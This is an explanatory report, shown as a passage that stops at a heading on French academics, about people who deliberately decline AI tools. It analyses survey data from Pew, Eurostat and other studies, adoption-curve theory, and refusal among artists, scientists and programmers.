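# Deliberate non-use of AI and its effects on adoption forecasts and societal resilience

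## What deliberate non-use is and how it is measured

Deliberate non-use of AI means choosing not to use artificial-intelligence tools despite knowing about them and being able to use them. These tools are mostly generative AI, meaning programs such as ChatGPT that produce text, computer code or pictures on request. ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022, and by early 2026 about half of American adults used a chatbot of some kind. Of the rest, some have considered the tools and declined, others lack the money, skill or internet connection to use them, and quite a few have never given the matter much thought.

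The size of each group matters for adoption forecasts and societal resilience. Companies and governments that count every non-user as a future user will forecast too much AI adoption if some non-users never change their minds. People who still work without AI may also add to a society's fallback capacity, the amount of essential work that people can still do when a system fails. That capacity can shrink through deskilling, in which people lose the ability to do a task unaided after a machine has taken over part of it. Some laws and products are meant to preserve an AI-free option, a way to get a service or do a task without AI.

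### Kinds of non-user

Research on the early internet mostly treated people who stayed offline as a problem to solve. Kellner, Massou and Morelli (2010), in *(Re)Examining the Non-Use of ICT*, credit the sociologist Sally Wyatt with changing that from 1999 onward. Wyatt sorted non-users by whether they had ever used the technology and whether they chose to stay away. Crump and McIlroy, in *The digital divide*, describe the four resulting groups, drawing on her work with Graham Thomas and Tiziana Terranova. Resisters have never used the internet because they do not want to. Rejecters used it and stopped by choice. Excluded people never had access. The expelled, Wyatt's term as given by Baumer, Ames and colleagues in *Why study technology non-use?*, had access but lost it because of cost or because an institution withdrew it.

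The scheme applies to AI fairly easily. An illustrator who has never used an image generator, as a matter of principle, is a resister, and a programmer who dropped a coding assistant after a month is a rejecter. Someone with no usable internet connection is excluded. An office worker whose employer cancelled the licence, and who cannot pay for one at home, is expelled.

Surveys rarely ask enough to sort people into all four of Wyatt's categories, so broader terms are useful. A non-user is someone who reports not using AI tools during the period a survey asks about. Deliberate non-users are Wyatt's resisters and rejecters. Excluded non-users lack access, skill, money or awareness, and include those Wyatt calls the expelled. A discontinuer is anyone who used a technology and stopped, for any reason.

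These categories are easier to define than to apply to real people. In the early 2000s, a council housing block in Wellington, New Zealand, had a free computer room on its ground floor, with volunteers to help. Crump and McIlroy surveyed 125 tenants who did not use it. Most (78%) knew the room existed, and 63% said they had no interest in using it in future. When offered eleven possible reasons, the uninterested tenants most often picked "not interested", and Crump and McIlroy class them as resisters. That is probably right for many of them. But 82% of the tenants did not know the opening hours, the door sometimes stayed locked when no volunteer came, and the internet connection had been unreliable for the first several months. A tenant who came down twice, found nothing working and lost interest would count as a deliberate non-user in the survey, despite being closer to an excluded one.

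Conversely, someone relying only on usage figures could mistake people who want to use AI for people who have refused it. In *Attention to Non-Adopters*, Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 Americans who rarely or never used chatbots, and many wanted to learn but had no one to teach them.

*Beyond The User* (Satchell and Dourish, 2009) argues that refusal should be taken seriously in its own right. It was written for designers of computer systems, who tend to see non-users as future customers and their objections as obstacles to a sale. Satchell and Dourish answer that people who refuse a technology are responding to the same thing as people who embrace it, and that the refusers' reasons reveal something about the technology. They use the example of the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machine looms in the nineteenth century. Following the historian E. P. Thompson,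 they argue that the Luddites were fighting the end of an older system of prices and livelihoods, and that the loom stood for that change.

"Beyond the User: Use and Non-use in HCI" distinguishes six forms of non-use. Lagging adoption means the person has not got round to using the technology yet. Active resistance is a considered refusal, for example to protect privacy or control over one's time. Disenchantment is reluctant or partial use by people who miss how things were done before. Disenfranchisement is exclusion because of money, place or disability. Displacement is use through somebody else, as when one villager owns a telephone and relays messages for the rest. Disinterest is a lack of interest in the technology.

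The paper is conceptual and states that its examples are not systematic data. In one, from an earlier study, four smokers blogged about trying to quit. All four failed, and they largely stopped blogging because they did not want to publish a failure. Cases like this show that non-use can be a considered choice, but not how common that is. Non-use out of disinterest involves very little deliberation. Displacement also matters more for AI than it might seem, because a man whose daughter puts his questions to ChatGPT counts as a non-user in any survey, even though he gets the answers.

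Many people fall between use and refusal. Limiters use AI but deliberately restrict how much. Baumer and colleagues describe the same habit with older technologies, such as giving up Facebook for Lent, and also describe people who want to stop but do not. Adoption surveys count limiters as users, and questions about frequency do not identify them, since a person may use a chatbot once a month out of principle or because they have no need to use it more often.

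### The adoption curve and its ceiling

An adoption curve shows the share of a population that has adopted a technology over time. It is often S-shaped, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then flattening at a level called the adoption ceiling. Even when no individual changes their habits, the curve can rise slowly through cohort replacement, as older people die and younger people with different habits come of age.

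The American sociologist Everett Rogers, whose theory dates from 1962, divided adopters into five groups by how early they adopt. An open marketing textbook from the CAUL OER Collective gives the usual split: innovators are the first 2.5%, early adopters the next 13.5%, the early majority 34%, the late majority another 34%, and laggards the final 16%. These percentages are shares of the people who adopt, as the Universal Marketing Dictionary's *Adopter Categories* points out, so the scheme leaves out anyone who never does.

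This matters as soon as someone tries to place a real figure on the curve. Suppose 49% of adults use chatbots. If everyone will eventually do so, the early majority is just finishing and half the growth is still to come. If the ceiling is 60%, then 49% is already about four fifths of everyone who will ever adopt, and only the laggards are left. The survey figure is the same in both cases, and nothing in it reveals which one is true. (The formulas that forecasters fit to such curves run into the same difficulty.)

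Adoption ceilings can also move. In the 1980s, Rogers used American seat belts in *Diffusion of Innovations* as his example of an adoption curve that had levelled off, at about 20 to 25% of people. US states then began to make wearing them compulsory, and use today is around 90%.

*Individual Resistance to IT Innovations*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, criticizes the label "laggard" as faintly insulting and the scheme for assuming that everyone in the target population eventually adopts. Rogers himself criticized a related assumption, that everyone ought to adopt. He argued that most research on the spread of innovations implied that all members of a society should adopt them quickly, without altering or rejecting them, and he called this the pro-innovation bias. He attributed it partly to funding, since the organizations promoting an innovation often paid for the studies, and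 partly to the fact that successful innovations leave more records than rejected ones. His most serious counterexample was infant formula in poor countries. Families who could not afford enough powder diluted it, often with polluted water, and babies died, so mothers who were slow to adopt formula were protecting their children.

The prediction that everyone will adopt is harder to dismiss. Many people who look like refusers adopt later, and a survey taken on a single date cannot distinguish late adopters from people who will never adopt.

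### Why the headline figures differ

Three recent estimates of generative AI use differ widely. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, a running monitor of adoption surveys, reports that 62% of US adults used it at work or in private life in May 2026. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found in February 2026 that 49% of US adults use AI chatbots, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High*. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, reports that 33% of people in the EU used generative AI in 2025. If everyone else is counted as a non-user, the shares of non-users are 38%, 51% and 67%.

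The two American figures, 62% and 49%, are 13 points apart, and age may explain the largest part of the gap. Bick, Blandin and Deming, whose survey is one of those behind the Stanford monitor, interview people aged 18 to 64. Pew includes older people, and only 23% of its respondents aged 65 and over use chatbots. That age group makes up a little under a quarter of American adults, so leaving it out would raise Pew's 49% to roughly 57%. Age would therefore explain about eight of the 13 points if the 62% comes from a working-age sample, but none if it comes from adults of all ages.

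The three months between the surveys account for a little more of the difference. Pew's figure for chatbot use rose from 33% in 2024 to 49%, although Pew changed its wording in between. The share who had ever tried ChatGPT rose from 34% in mid-2025 to 44%. At either rate, the increase over three months would be about two to four points. The rest of the difference probably comes from the wording of the question. "Generative AI tools" includes image generators and writing assistants that a person might not call chatbots, so it should count more people, but there is no good way to estimate how many more.

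The EU figure is 16 points below Pew's. Eurostat surveys people aged 16 to 74 and normally asks about the previous three months, whereas Pew asks whether people use chatbots, without specifying a period. The three-month window cannot matter much. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, nearly 90% of American users use these tools every week, so even a strict cut-off would remove only about a tenth of users, or five points. The survey date matters more. If the European interviews took place around the middle of 2025, and Europeans were taking up AI at the American pace, the delay accounts for five to ten points. That leaves one to 11 points for a real difference between the two populations. The upper end looks likelier, since Eurostat asks about a broader category than chatbots and excludes people over 74, both of which should raise its figure.

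Survey estimates of how often people use AI also differ. In Pew's survey, roughly one in four American adults uses a chatbot daily. The Stanford monitor has more users, but only a quarter of them report daily use, or about 15% of adults. Differences in age range or date cannot easily explain why the survey with more users has fewer daily users. The likelier cause is what each survey lets people count as "daily".

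Surveys disagree about whether the use of AI at work is rising or falling. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that Hartley and colleagues find adoption falling, while the polling company Gallup and Bick, Blandin and Deming find it still rising towards 50%. The share of workers using AI falls only if more people stop than start, or if the mix of people in the survey changes. If Hartley and colleagues are right, people who stop may therefore already outnumber those who start in American workplaces. Two surveys against one is weak grounds for choosing between them, particularly because the three differ in sample and question wording. A decline is plausible. When researchers surveyed senior executives in seven countries between May and July 2026, firms in most of those countries expected to use generative AI less.

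### People whom surveys miss, and AI that people miss

Much research on attitudes to AI recruits participants through online platforms that pay people small sums for short tasks. Zhou and colleagues checked how this affects the count of non-users. In September 2025 they asked 500 American participants on one such platform, Prolific, whether they had ever used a chat model, and fewer than 5% had not. They compared this with Pew's 2025 figures, in which 66% of US adults had never used ChatGPT. The questions differ, since someone who had used only Google's Gemini would count as a non-user in Pew's survey but as a user in the Prolific one. That difference cannot explain a 60-point gap, though, because even in February 2026 half of American adults were not using any chatbot.

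Researchers can correct for the shortage of non-users in paid online samples by screening out users, as Zhou and colleagues did for a survey of 136 non-adopters and 94 adopters, but screening does not make the remaining non-users representative. Everyone in such a sample owns a device, has a connection and is comfortable enough online to earn money there. The sample therefore misses the most excluded people and overstates the share of non-users who abstain deliberately. Definitions also differ between surveys. Zhou and colleagues counted people who open a chatbot once every couple of months as non-adopters, but a survey covering the past three months would count most of them as users.

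The other bias comes from embedded AI, which is AI built into another product or service, so people encounter it without choosing to. The most common example is the summaries at the top of search results. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab warns that self-reports may miss this kind of use, along with the use of older features such as autocomplete. When Pew asked US adults about search summaries, 60% said they read them, about 30% said they did not, and 10% were unsure. Since only 49% use chatbots, at least 11% of adults read AI summaries but don't use a chatbot. They make up at least a fifth of those counted as non-users based on the chatbot question.

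Whether to count embedded AI as use depends on the purpose of the study. Zhou and colleagues exclude it because they are studying intentional use. That is sensible for a study of refusal, since people cannot decline something they have not noticed. But an estimate of how many people an AI failure would affect should include it. Someone who truthfully reports never having opened a chatbot may still get her medical information from a summary that a language model wrote.

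## The half of American adults who do not use chatbots

Pew's survey of February 2026 is the most detailed source on Americans who don't use chatbots. It covered 5,119 adults from a nationally representative standing panel, and 51% of them said they never use one. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports these non-users' reasons and whether they expected to start within a year. Combining their answers with European surveys gives a rough estimate that around three in ten American adults deliberately avoid chatbots, of whom perhaps half look firmly decided.

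### Who the non-users are

Age makes the largest difference. The share of adults who never use a chatbot is 34% among those under 30, 39% among those aged 30 to 49, 58% among those aged 50 to 64, and 77% among those 65 and older. Weighted by population, adults 65 and older make up about a third of non-users.

Non-use is similar among White (54%), Black (51%) and Hispanic (50%) adults, but much lower among Asian adults (29%). The Asian figure represents only English speakers, so it may understate non-use. According to the full report from Pew Research Center (2026), though, the gap persists after controlling for gender, age, income and education. Men and women use chatbots at nearly the same rate, as do Republicans and Democrats.

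Adults under 30 are almost three times as likely as those over 65 to use a chatbot, even though they are the most pessimistic age group about AI. Of under-30s, 48% expect AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 35% of over-65s, so hostility to AI does not explain the gap in use. The two groups differ more in awareness and confidence. Among over-65s, 30% have heard nothing at all about chatbots, compared with 5% of under-30s, and only 6% feel very or extremely confident using one, compared with about 30% of under-30s.

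The awareness figures put an upper limit on how much non-use can be refusal, because adults who have heard nothing about chatbots cannot have refused them. If none of these adults use chatbots, which seems a safe assumption, dividing their share of the population by the share who are non-users gives the proportion of non-users who are unaware of chatbots.

| Group | Never use chatbots | Have heard nothing about them | Unaware, as a share of non-users |
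| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All adults | 51% | 13% | 25% |
| Ages 18–29 | 34% | 5% | 15% |
| Ages 30–49 | 39% | 7% | 18% |
| Ages 50–64 | 58% | 11% | 19% |
| Ages 65 and over | 77% | 30% | 39% |
| Lower income | 59% | 20% | 34% |
| Middle income | 51% | 10% | 20% |
| Upper income | 34% | 4% | 12% |

Lack of awareness alone excludes about a quarter of American non-users. Non-users who are young or well off are much more likely to have chosen not to use chatbots than those who are old or poor.

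### Reasons and plans

Pew asked non-users whether each of five possible reasons for not using chatbots was a major reason, a minor reason or not a reason. The most common was lack of interest, which 83% called a reason and 60% called a major one. Next came concern about what happens to personal information (79% and 54%) and distrust of the accuracy of the answers (76% and 45%). Not knowing how to use chatbots was a reason for 55% and a major one for 29%. Worry about being judged for using them was a reason for 14% and a major one for 3%.

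These shares add up to just over 300%, so the average non-user accepted about three of the five reasons. This overlap makes it hard to separate refusers from other non-users, since someone may be uninterested, worried about privacy and unsure how to begin at the same time.

Saying "not interested" also doesn't always reflect a considered choice. A quarter of non-users have heard nothing about chatbots, and only 17% of non-users did not give lack of interest as a reason, so at least 8% said they were uninterested in something they had heard nothing about. The true overlap is probably larger. For these people, "not interested" is closer to "not familiar", and it would be a mistake to count them as having considered chatbots and decided against them.

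Plans for the coming year look like a cleaner measure. Of the non-users, 40% said they were not at all likely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, and another 27% said not too likely. Some 16% thought it somewhat likely, 5% very or extremely likely, and 12% were not sure. Multiplying by the 51% who are non-users turns these into shares of all adults:

- The "not at all likely" group is about 20% of adults.
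- Everyone who called it unlikely, including that group, is about 34%.
- Those who thought it at least somewhat likely are about 11%.
- The unsure are about 6%.

If everyone in the "likely" group followed through and nobody else moved, use would rise from 49% to about 60% in a year.

These answers are expectations, and expecting not to use a chatbot is not quite the same as refusing to. A widower with nobody to show him how a chatbot works may be sure he won't be using one by next February, even if he has no objection to it. A copywriter who objects to AI on principle may answer "somewhat likely" because she expects her employer to make her use it.

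South Korean surveys give some idea of how quickly non-users start using AI. The technology news site DigitalToday reported a government survey in which the share of South Koreans who had used generative AI rose from 24.0% in 2024 to 38.9% in 2025, so about a fifth of those who had never used it tried it within the year. In a separate survey by the Ministry of Science and ICT, also reported by DigitalToday, the share rose by 11.2 points to 44.5%, which means about a sixth of the previous year's non-users had started. Both fractions are close to the 21% of American non-users who thought they would probably start.

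Use grew much faster in Japan. In *個人におけるAI利用* ("AI use by individuals"), Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reports that the share of people who had used at least one generative AI service rose from 26.7% to 58.8% in a single year, which means 44% of non-users tried one. For the same to happen in the United States, every non-user who was unsure or thought it likely would have to start, along with about one in six of those who called it unlikely. The Japanese figure counts anyone who has ever tried a service, so it overstates the number of regular users. Even so, an American who says "unlikely" in a Pew survey may still start later.

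British data allow a weaker test. *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Fenton, Bellamy and Radukic, 2026) reports a survey from early 2024 in which 38% of adults who had heard of AI expected to use chatbots at least monthly over the next year, and 34% expected not to use them at all. More recently, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reported that half of Britons use AI weekly. Regular use seems to have exceeded what people expected. But this does not show that people who expected to avoid chatbots started using them, since half of Britons could be using AI weekly even if the entire 34% had abstained. The longer record of Americans who stayed off the internet is a better test of such intentions.

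### How the question changes the answer

European statistics seem to contradict Pew's, which suggest that privacy keeps most non-users away. In 2025, Eurostat asked non-users across the EU for their main reason and could record only one per person. According to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026), 64% said they had no need of generative AI, 14% did not know how to use it, 9% did not know it existed, and just 7% named privacy or security.

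Spain's figures help explain the difference because the national statistics institute, INE, let people give several reasons. The table lists the ways of asking from most permissive to strictest.

| Reason | US, major or minor | US, major only | Spain, several answers | EU, one main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not interested, or no need | 83% | 60% | 67% | 64% |
| Privacy or security | 79% | 54% | 44% | 7% |
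| Do not know how to use it | 55% | 29% | 43% | 14% |
| Did not know it existed | not offered | not offered | 25% | 9% |

The share of non-users who cite no need is almost the same in Spain as in the EU as a whole, despite the different answer formats. But the share who cite privacy is 7% in the EU and 44% in Spain, probably because people who worry about privacy usually have another reason that they would put first. Spaniards might instead worry more about privacy than other Europeans, but a sixfold difference would be very surprising between populations that agree so closely on need. If Spaniards are typical, only about one in six non-users with privacy concerns would name privacy as the main obstacle.

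The American figure is higher still, probably because Pew asked people about each reason in turn. Someone who would not have mentioned privacy unprompted can easily agree that it is a "minor reason". Without the minor reasons, the American figure falls to 54%, fairly close to Spain's 44%.

The main reason non-users give Eurostat indicates what would have to change first, and it suggests that a guarantee of privacy would by itself persuade few Europeans. The longer lists of reasons show which obstacles would remain after that change. For example, a man who has no use for a chatbot today may find one when his employer changes the software, and his worry about privacy would then start to matter.

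The question format also affects how many people look like deliberate non-users. In Spain, 67% of non-users said they had no need for the tools and 43% said they did not know how to use them. Since these add up to 110%, at least a tenth gave both answers. Eurostat's question allows only one reason, so each of these people would be counted under whichever came to mind first.

The reasons for non-use vary with education in Spain, much as they vary with income in America. Among Spanish non-users who had not completed primary school, 44% did not know the tools existed and 59% did not know how to use them. Among those with doctorates, the shares were 13% and 33%. The 33% is a little surprising, since the tools take questions in ordinary language. Some of these people may have meant that they did not know how to get anything worthwhile out of the tools, which is partly a lack of skill and partly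 a judgment about the tools.

Other surveys find different leading reasons. The Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust* describes a survey of 3,727 UK adults in which 38% named lack of trust in AI's outputs as the main barrier to adoption. The word "barrier" may partly explain this result, because it prompts people to think of obstacles rather than a lack of need.

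In South Korea, the Korea Times article *4 in 10 Koreans use generative AI* attributed the majority's non-use to a lack of digital literacy. The survey it reported covered 4,324 internet users aged 18 to 72 who all used a smartphone at least once a day, so a lack of general digital literacy is a weak explanation for most of the non-users. Unfamiliarity with AI in particular would be more plausible.

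### Non-users who would like to start

Unlike the large surveys, the Italian study *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) separates non-users who chose not to use chatbots from those who could not. The researchers surveyed 1,906 Italian-speaking adults between May and August 2025, and 373 of them had not used a chatbot in the past 12 months. They classed 222 of these (59.5%) as deliberate non-users, who preferred not to use chatbots or saw no use for them. The other 151 (40.5%) did not know about chatbots or did not know how to use them.

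Non-users were also asked what would make them more likely to use chatbots. In the group held back by knowledge or skill, 70.2% wanted help understanding and using the tools. Both groups wanted assurances about privacy and reliability. Deliberate non-users were more likely to have no interest at all in future use (31.9% against 12.6%), but about two thirds of them did not rule it out.

The sample is unrepresentative, however. People volunteered for the survey after seeing it on social media, in messaging groups or in newspapers, and 80% of them used chatbots, compared with Eurostat's figure of 20% for Italy in the same year. About 69% of the participants were graduates, compared with about 15% of Italians. Savoldi and colleagues reweighted the results by gender, age and region and found little change, but they did not reweight by education, where the sample is most skewed. In Spain, less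 educated non-users were much more likely to be unaware of AI or unable to use it. If Italy is similar, the true share of non-users there who deliberately avoid chatbots is below 59.5%.

Many of the 23 Americans whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed for the Stanford study wanted to learn to use chatbots. The participants were aged 20 to 67 and came from nine states. One had heard about ChatGPT from a younger sister, who promised to teach her but never did. Another said she both loved and hated learning new technology. Long chatbot answers were a barrier for participants who spoke English as a second language, and some struggled with typing or reading on a screen.

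In an accompanying survey, Zhou and colleagues asked 230 people to pick the three tasks that mattered most to them. Non-adopters were more than four times as likely as adopters to choose physical tasks, and 60% more likely to choose caring for others. Adopters leaned towards writing, reading and creative work. A chatbot is more obviously useful for drafting reports than for lifting a disabled parent, so someone who spends the day doing the latter is right to report "no need". But over half of the interviewees also talked about the planning involved in domestic work. One, who had to fit children from two school grades into a single timetable, said a chatbot that could do it would be a huge relief. Chatbots can now do a fair amount of this planning, so part of "no need" comes from not knowing what the tools can do.

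It is doubtful how far these findings apply to non-users in general. Zhou and colleagues counted occasional users as non-adopters, and one would expect those people to be open to using chatbots more. People who reject AI on principle also have less reason to agree to an interview about it. Zhou and colleagues argue for designing chatbots around non-users' needs, and they present the interviews as a way to describe the range of non-users, not to estimate how common each type is. Pew's figures suggest that a sizeable minority are willing to use chatbots but have trouble getting started. Among American non-users, 33% either thought they might start within a year or were not sure, and 29% said not knowing how to use chatbots was a major reason they didn't.

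### How much of it is deliberate

One way to estimate the number of deliberate non-users is to take the 51% of American adults who do not use chatbots and subtract those who have not heard of them or do not know how to use them.

Thirteen percent of adults have never heard of chatbots, and 29% of non-users, or 15% of adults, say not knowing how to use chatbots is a major reason they don't. The overlap between these groups is unknown. If there is none, the groups together make up 28% of adults, and other non-users make up 23%. If everyone who is unaware of chatbots also gave lack of know-how as a major reason, the groups make up only 15%, and other non-users make up 36%. The second case is more plausible, because a person who has never heard of chatbots can hardly know how to use one.

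European evidence gives similar estimates. Applying the Italian share of 59.5% to the 51% of American adults who do not use chatbots gives 30% of all adults. In the EU, 71% of non-users gave lack of need or privacy as their main reason, which would correspond to 36% of American adults. Both estimates are probably too high, because the Italian sample was unusually educated and the EU figure counts every "no need" answer as a choice. A reasonable central estimate is around 30%, with a range from the low twenties to the mid-thirties.

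Firm refusers are fewer. The 20% of adults who are non-users and "not at all likely" to start include some who are excluded. In the Italian sample, about 90 non-users had no interest whatever in future use, and 71 of those were deliberate non-users. Applying that ratio to the American 20% gives 16%, or roughly one adult in six. (This borrows a ratio from a small and unrepresentative group, so it could easily be off by several points.)

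Most deliberate non-users seem more uninterested than opposed. When European non-users could give only one reason, nine times as many chose lack of need as chose privacy concerns. More than half of American non-users call privacy a major reason, but that objection is easy to hold for people who have no use for chatbots anyway. Some illustrators and programmers are different because they refuse on professional grounds, but general surveys include too few of them to describe the group.

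### Users who hold back

Counts of non-users leave out people who use AI but deliberately limit how much. The best evidence on them comes from a Deltapoll survey of 2,055 UK adults, carried out from 12 to 15 June 2026. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42% said they deliberately limit the amount of AI they use. The most common reason was concern about data privacy, security and compliance (29%), followed by a preference for their existing way of working (22%).

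The 42% probably includes some people who limit their use of AI by not using it at all. YouGov found that half of Britons use AI every week, so if only weekly users could be limiters, more than four in five of them would have to be limiting their use. More likely, many of the 42% use AI rarely or never. It is therefore unknown how many of them are limiters in the strict sense, meaning people who use AI but limit how much.

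*AI: the growing UK pushback* (Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues, 2026) found that Gen Z, the generation born from the late 1990s onwards, are more likely than older people both to use AI regularly and to limit their use, even though they are overwhelmingly confident in their ability. Young Americans surveyed by Pew also combine heavy use with pessimism. Gen Z may be more likely to limit their use partly because cutting down means little to people who rarely use AI. But the pattern goes against the assumption that familiarity brings enthusiasm, a point Stilgoe makes about the companies that sell AI.

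King's College London also states that when people choose not to use AI, "it isn't because they lack the skills". That is nearly true by definition, since people who lack the skills have little choice. It is compatible with the Spanish and American figures, which show that lack of know-how is common among non-users as a whole. The survey also found that the share of UK adults who think AI has more risks than benefits rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026, while the share who see more benefits fell from 38% to 34%. These changes do not amount to a collapse in public support, and with about 2,000 respondents, sampling error alone can move each figure by two points.

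Limiting one's use of AI is also harder than it sounds. In the same survey, 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI even if they wanted to. Fenton and colleagues found in early 2024 that 72% of British adults who had heard of AI had used predictive text in the past month, twice the share who had used a chatbot. A person who gives up chatbots still encounters AI in their phone's predictive text.

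### People who have stopped

There is much less evidence on people who tried chatbots and stopped, and Pew does not report them separately. Before 2026 Pew asked whether people had *ever used* a chatbot, so someone who tried ChatGPT once and dropped it still counted as a user. The 2026 figures count people who say they "ever use" one, and the same person could reasonably answer no. The 51% therefore includes some people who stopped as well as those who never started. The change in wording also means that use may have risen slightly more since 2024 than it appears.

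The most visible attempt to get people to stop using chatbots is "QuitGPT", a proposed boycott of ChatGPT. Euronews (2026) reports that it surged in popularity after OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, signed a deal in February with the US Department of War over military use of its AI. The boycott's popularity does not show how many people left ChatGPT, and those who did may have switched to a rival chatbot and so remained AI users. Pew's fieldwork ended on 23 February, too early to show much of any effect.

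Later surveys do not suggest that young people are giving up AI in large numbers. *What UK Teenagers think in 2026* (Forrest, 2026) reports a Survation poll of 2,087 British teenagers, published in October. About 60% used generative AI, a quarter of them daily or almost daily. The share who had used it for homework or coursework was 51%, up from 29% in 2023, and 28% were worried about AI. Still, four in ten were not using it, some perhaps because a parent or school forbade it. The share of non-users was 36% among Europeans aged 16 to 24 and 34% among Americans under 30, even though young people use AI more than other age groups do.

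## Artists, scientists and programmers who decline AI at work

Surveys of the general public don't show clearly how many non-users have considered AI and rejected it. Studies of single occupations give a better idea, because most illustrators and programmers know the tools, have access to them and can judge the results. Refusing is also harder at work than at home, since a client or manager may want the AI used. Even so, *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), from the Policy Institute at King's College London, reports that 37% of 1,215 UK workers surveyed in April 2026 said they rarely or never used AI for their job. Most of them have probably never taken a position on using AI, but many visual artists have.

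### Visual artists

Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 378 illustrators, graphic designers, tattoo artists and other visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 85% never used generative AI in their work, and 88% never used it to make images. Nearly all (99%) disliked it, 92% strongly.

These shares are almost certainly higher than in the profession as a whole. Jiang and colleagues recruited 35 of the artists at a convention or through trusted contacts and the other 343 through social media. They checked portfolios or similar evidence, which confirmed that respondents were artists but could not make their opinions representative. The survey was unpaid and was presented as being about AI's impact on the workplace, and Jiang, who is also an illustrator, started from a personal network.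 Artists who quietly use image generators had little reason to answer. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that strong negative views may be over-represented. The survey is therefore better evidence of how committed refusers work than of how many there are.

Some of these artists had tried AI tools and stopped. One illustrator wanted help with still images and short animations but never got a usable result. Another tried early versions of the image generators NightCafe and Midjourney, then gave them up after learning that the companies had gathered artists' work without permission. A better model might win back the first illustrator, but it would not resolve the second artist's objection to how the companies train their models.

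Artists who never use AI still have to deal with it. In the survey, 45% came across AI-generated images in their practice every day, another 25% did so weekly, and only 6% never did. Clients bring many of these images, and one 3D artist who does not use image generators has had to start from AI pictures that clients sent. Employers also push artists to use AI. If 88% never use image generators, about 45 of the artists use them at least occasionally, yet Jiang and colleagues describe only a handful as actively choosing to. Many of the rest probably gave in to an employer or client, a common explanation among artists who had used AI.

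About a third of the artists said their clients or superiors encouraged AI use, a third said they discouraged it, and a third reported neither. The encouragement came mostly from formal employers hoping to save time, and the discouragement mostly from freelancers' clients, who worried about copyright, quality and their reputation. One illustrator's publishing clients enforced a ban on AI, while the advertising clients were more relaxed about it. Many conventions ban AI art from their stalls, and some freelancers said customers chose them partly because they don't use AI. These artists refuse AI on principle, but refusing also helps their business, and a survey cannot easily separate the two motives.

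### Reasons beyond the artist's own job

For *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States between March and May 2024. Eight never used generative AI, six rarely did and one sometimes did. Only one of the 15 made a living mainly from art, so fear for their own income can't be the main reason most of them avoid AI. They talked instead about what artists owe each other.

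Fan artists already had a rule against "tracing", or copying, another artist's drawing without permission, though tracing a template published for that purpose is acceptable. One interviewee applied the same rule to AI and considered a model trained on willingly given art more ethical than one trained on art taken without asking. This objection is older than AI and does not depend on whether a court finds the training legal. Another interviewee felt guilty after once asking ChatGPT to explain a technical concept. She called it "almost a type of betrayal" of her values, because companies had trained the model without consent and artists were losing jobs to AI.

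A third kind of refusal is withholding work from AI training, which surveys of AI use do not measure. One artist who also refuses to use AI has stopped putting work online and shares it only in person, so that no company can train on it.

Few of the interviewees rejected every use of AI. A science-fiction writer would never let AI write her stories, but had used it to look things up and to edit pitch letters. Several interviewees liked the strange pictures from early image generators but lost interest as the results became more realistic.

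Taylor and colleagues recruited interviewees on Reddit and Twitter, offering $25 per interview and asking for people with positive or negative attitudes to AI. Mostly critics came forward, and the researchers then decided to focus on why they were sceptical, so the interviews do not show how common their reasons are.

### Scientists and software engineers

Programmers make a useful comparison because AI is unusually good at their work. In July and August 2025, O'Brien, Parker and colleagues surveyed 868 scientists who write code, nearly all of them at American universities, for *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025). They advertised in newsletters and online groups, wrote to 18,851 research employees at the University of Michigan, and offered a draw for five $100 prizes. This is still a convenience sample, though the survey's subject was less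 likely to attract people with a grievance than that of the artists' survey. About a quarter of respondents did not regularly use AI for programming, and 210 explained why in their own words.

The two most common reasons, given by 45 people each, were ethics and self-reliance, the worry that AI would keep them from becoming capable programmers. Among the ethical reasons, 25 people mentioned AI's environmental impact, 24 objected to the companies and their practices, and 13 expressed a general mistrust of AI. (One answer could count under several headings.) Only one of the 210 people mentioned cost or access. Scientists with more programming experience used AI slightly less often (correlation −0.12). Non-use in this group therefore has little to do with lacking technical ability.

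In *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025), Giray, Demirörs and colleagues surveyed 204 software practitioners in 38 countries between May and November 2025, reaching them through email, LinkedIn and acquaintances. About 20% did not use generative AI for their work, and 38 of those gave reasons.

| Reason for not using AI | Scientists who program (210) | Software engineers (38) |
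| --- | --- | --- |
| Would harm their own skills | 21% | under 10% |
| Ethical objections | 21% | under 10% |
| No need | 20% | 21% |
| Does not save time | 20% | no such category |
| Weak or inaccurate results | 19% | 19% |
| Lack of skill, or of time to learn | at most 13% | 23% |
| Privacy or security | 5% | 13% |
| Employer's policy or regulation | no such category | 10% |

The two groups cite lack of need and weak results at similar rates, but the engineers mention ethics less and lack of skill or time more. There are only 38 engineers, and their top three reasons are about one person apart, so the order means very little. Giray and colleagues report an interval less than a point wide around the 23%, but the sampling error for a group that small would be about 13 points either way, even if the sample were random.

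The gap on ethics may be real. At the scientists' rate, about eight of the 38 engineers would have raised an ethical objection, but at most three did. The true gap is probably smaller, because Giray and colleagues counted copyright separately. One plausible explanation is that university scientists largely choose their own tools, and many of them are students, who have good reason to care about learning. Engineers at companies have less choice, and those who object strongly enough may have given in or left before the survey.

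Complaints about quality are the most likely of these reasons to become outdated. Only 17 of the 609 scientists who named a main AI tool chose Claude Code or Cursor, which can carry out longer programming tasks with less supervision. Such tools have improved a great deal since then. A scientist who gave up after ChatGPT invented a function that did not exist might well think differently today. Someone who wants to learn to program or objects to AI's energy use has no such reason to reconsider.

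### French academics

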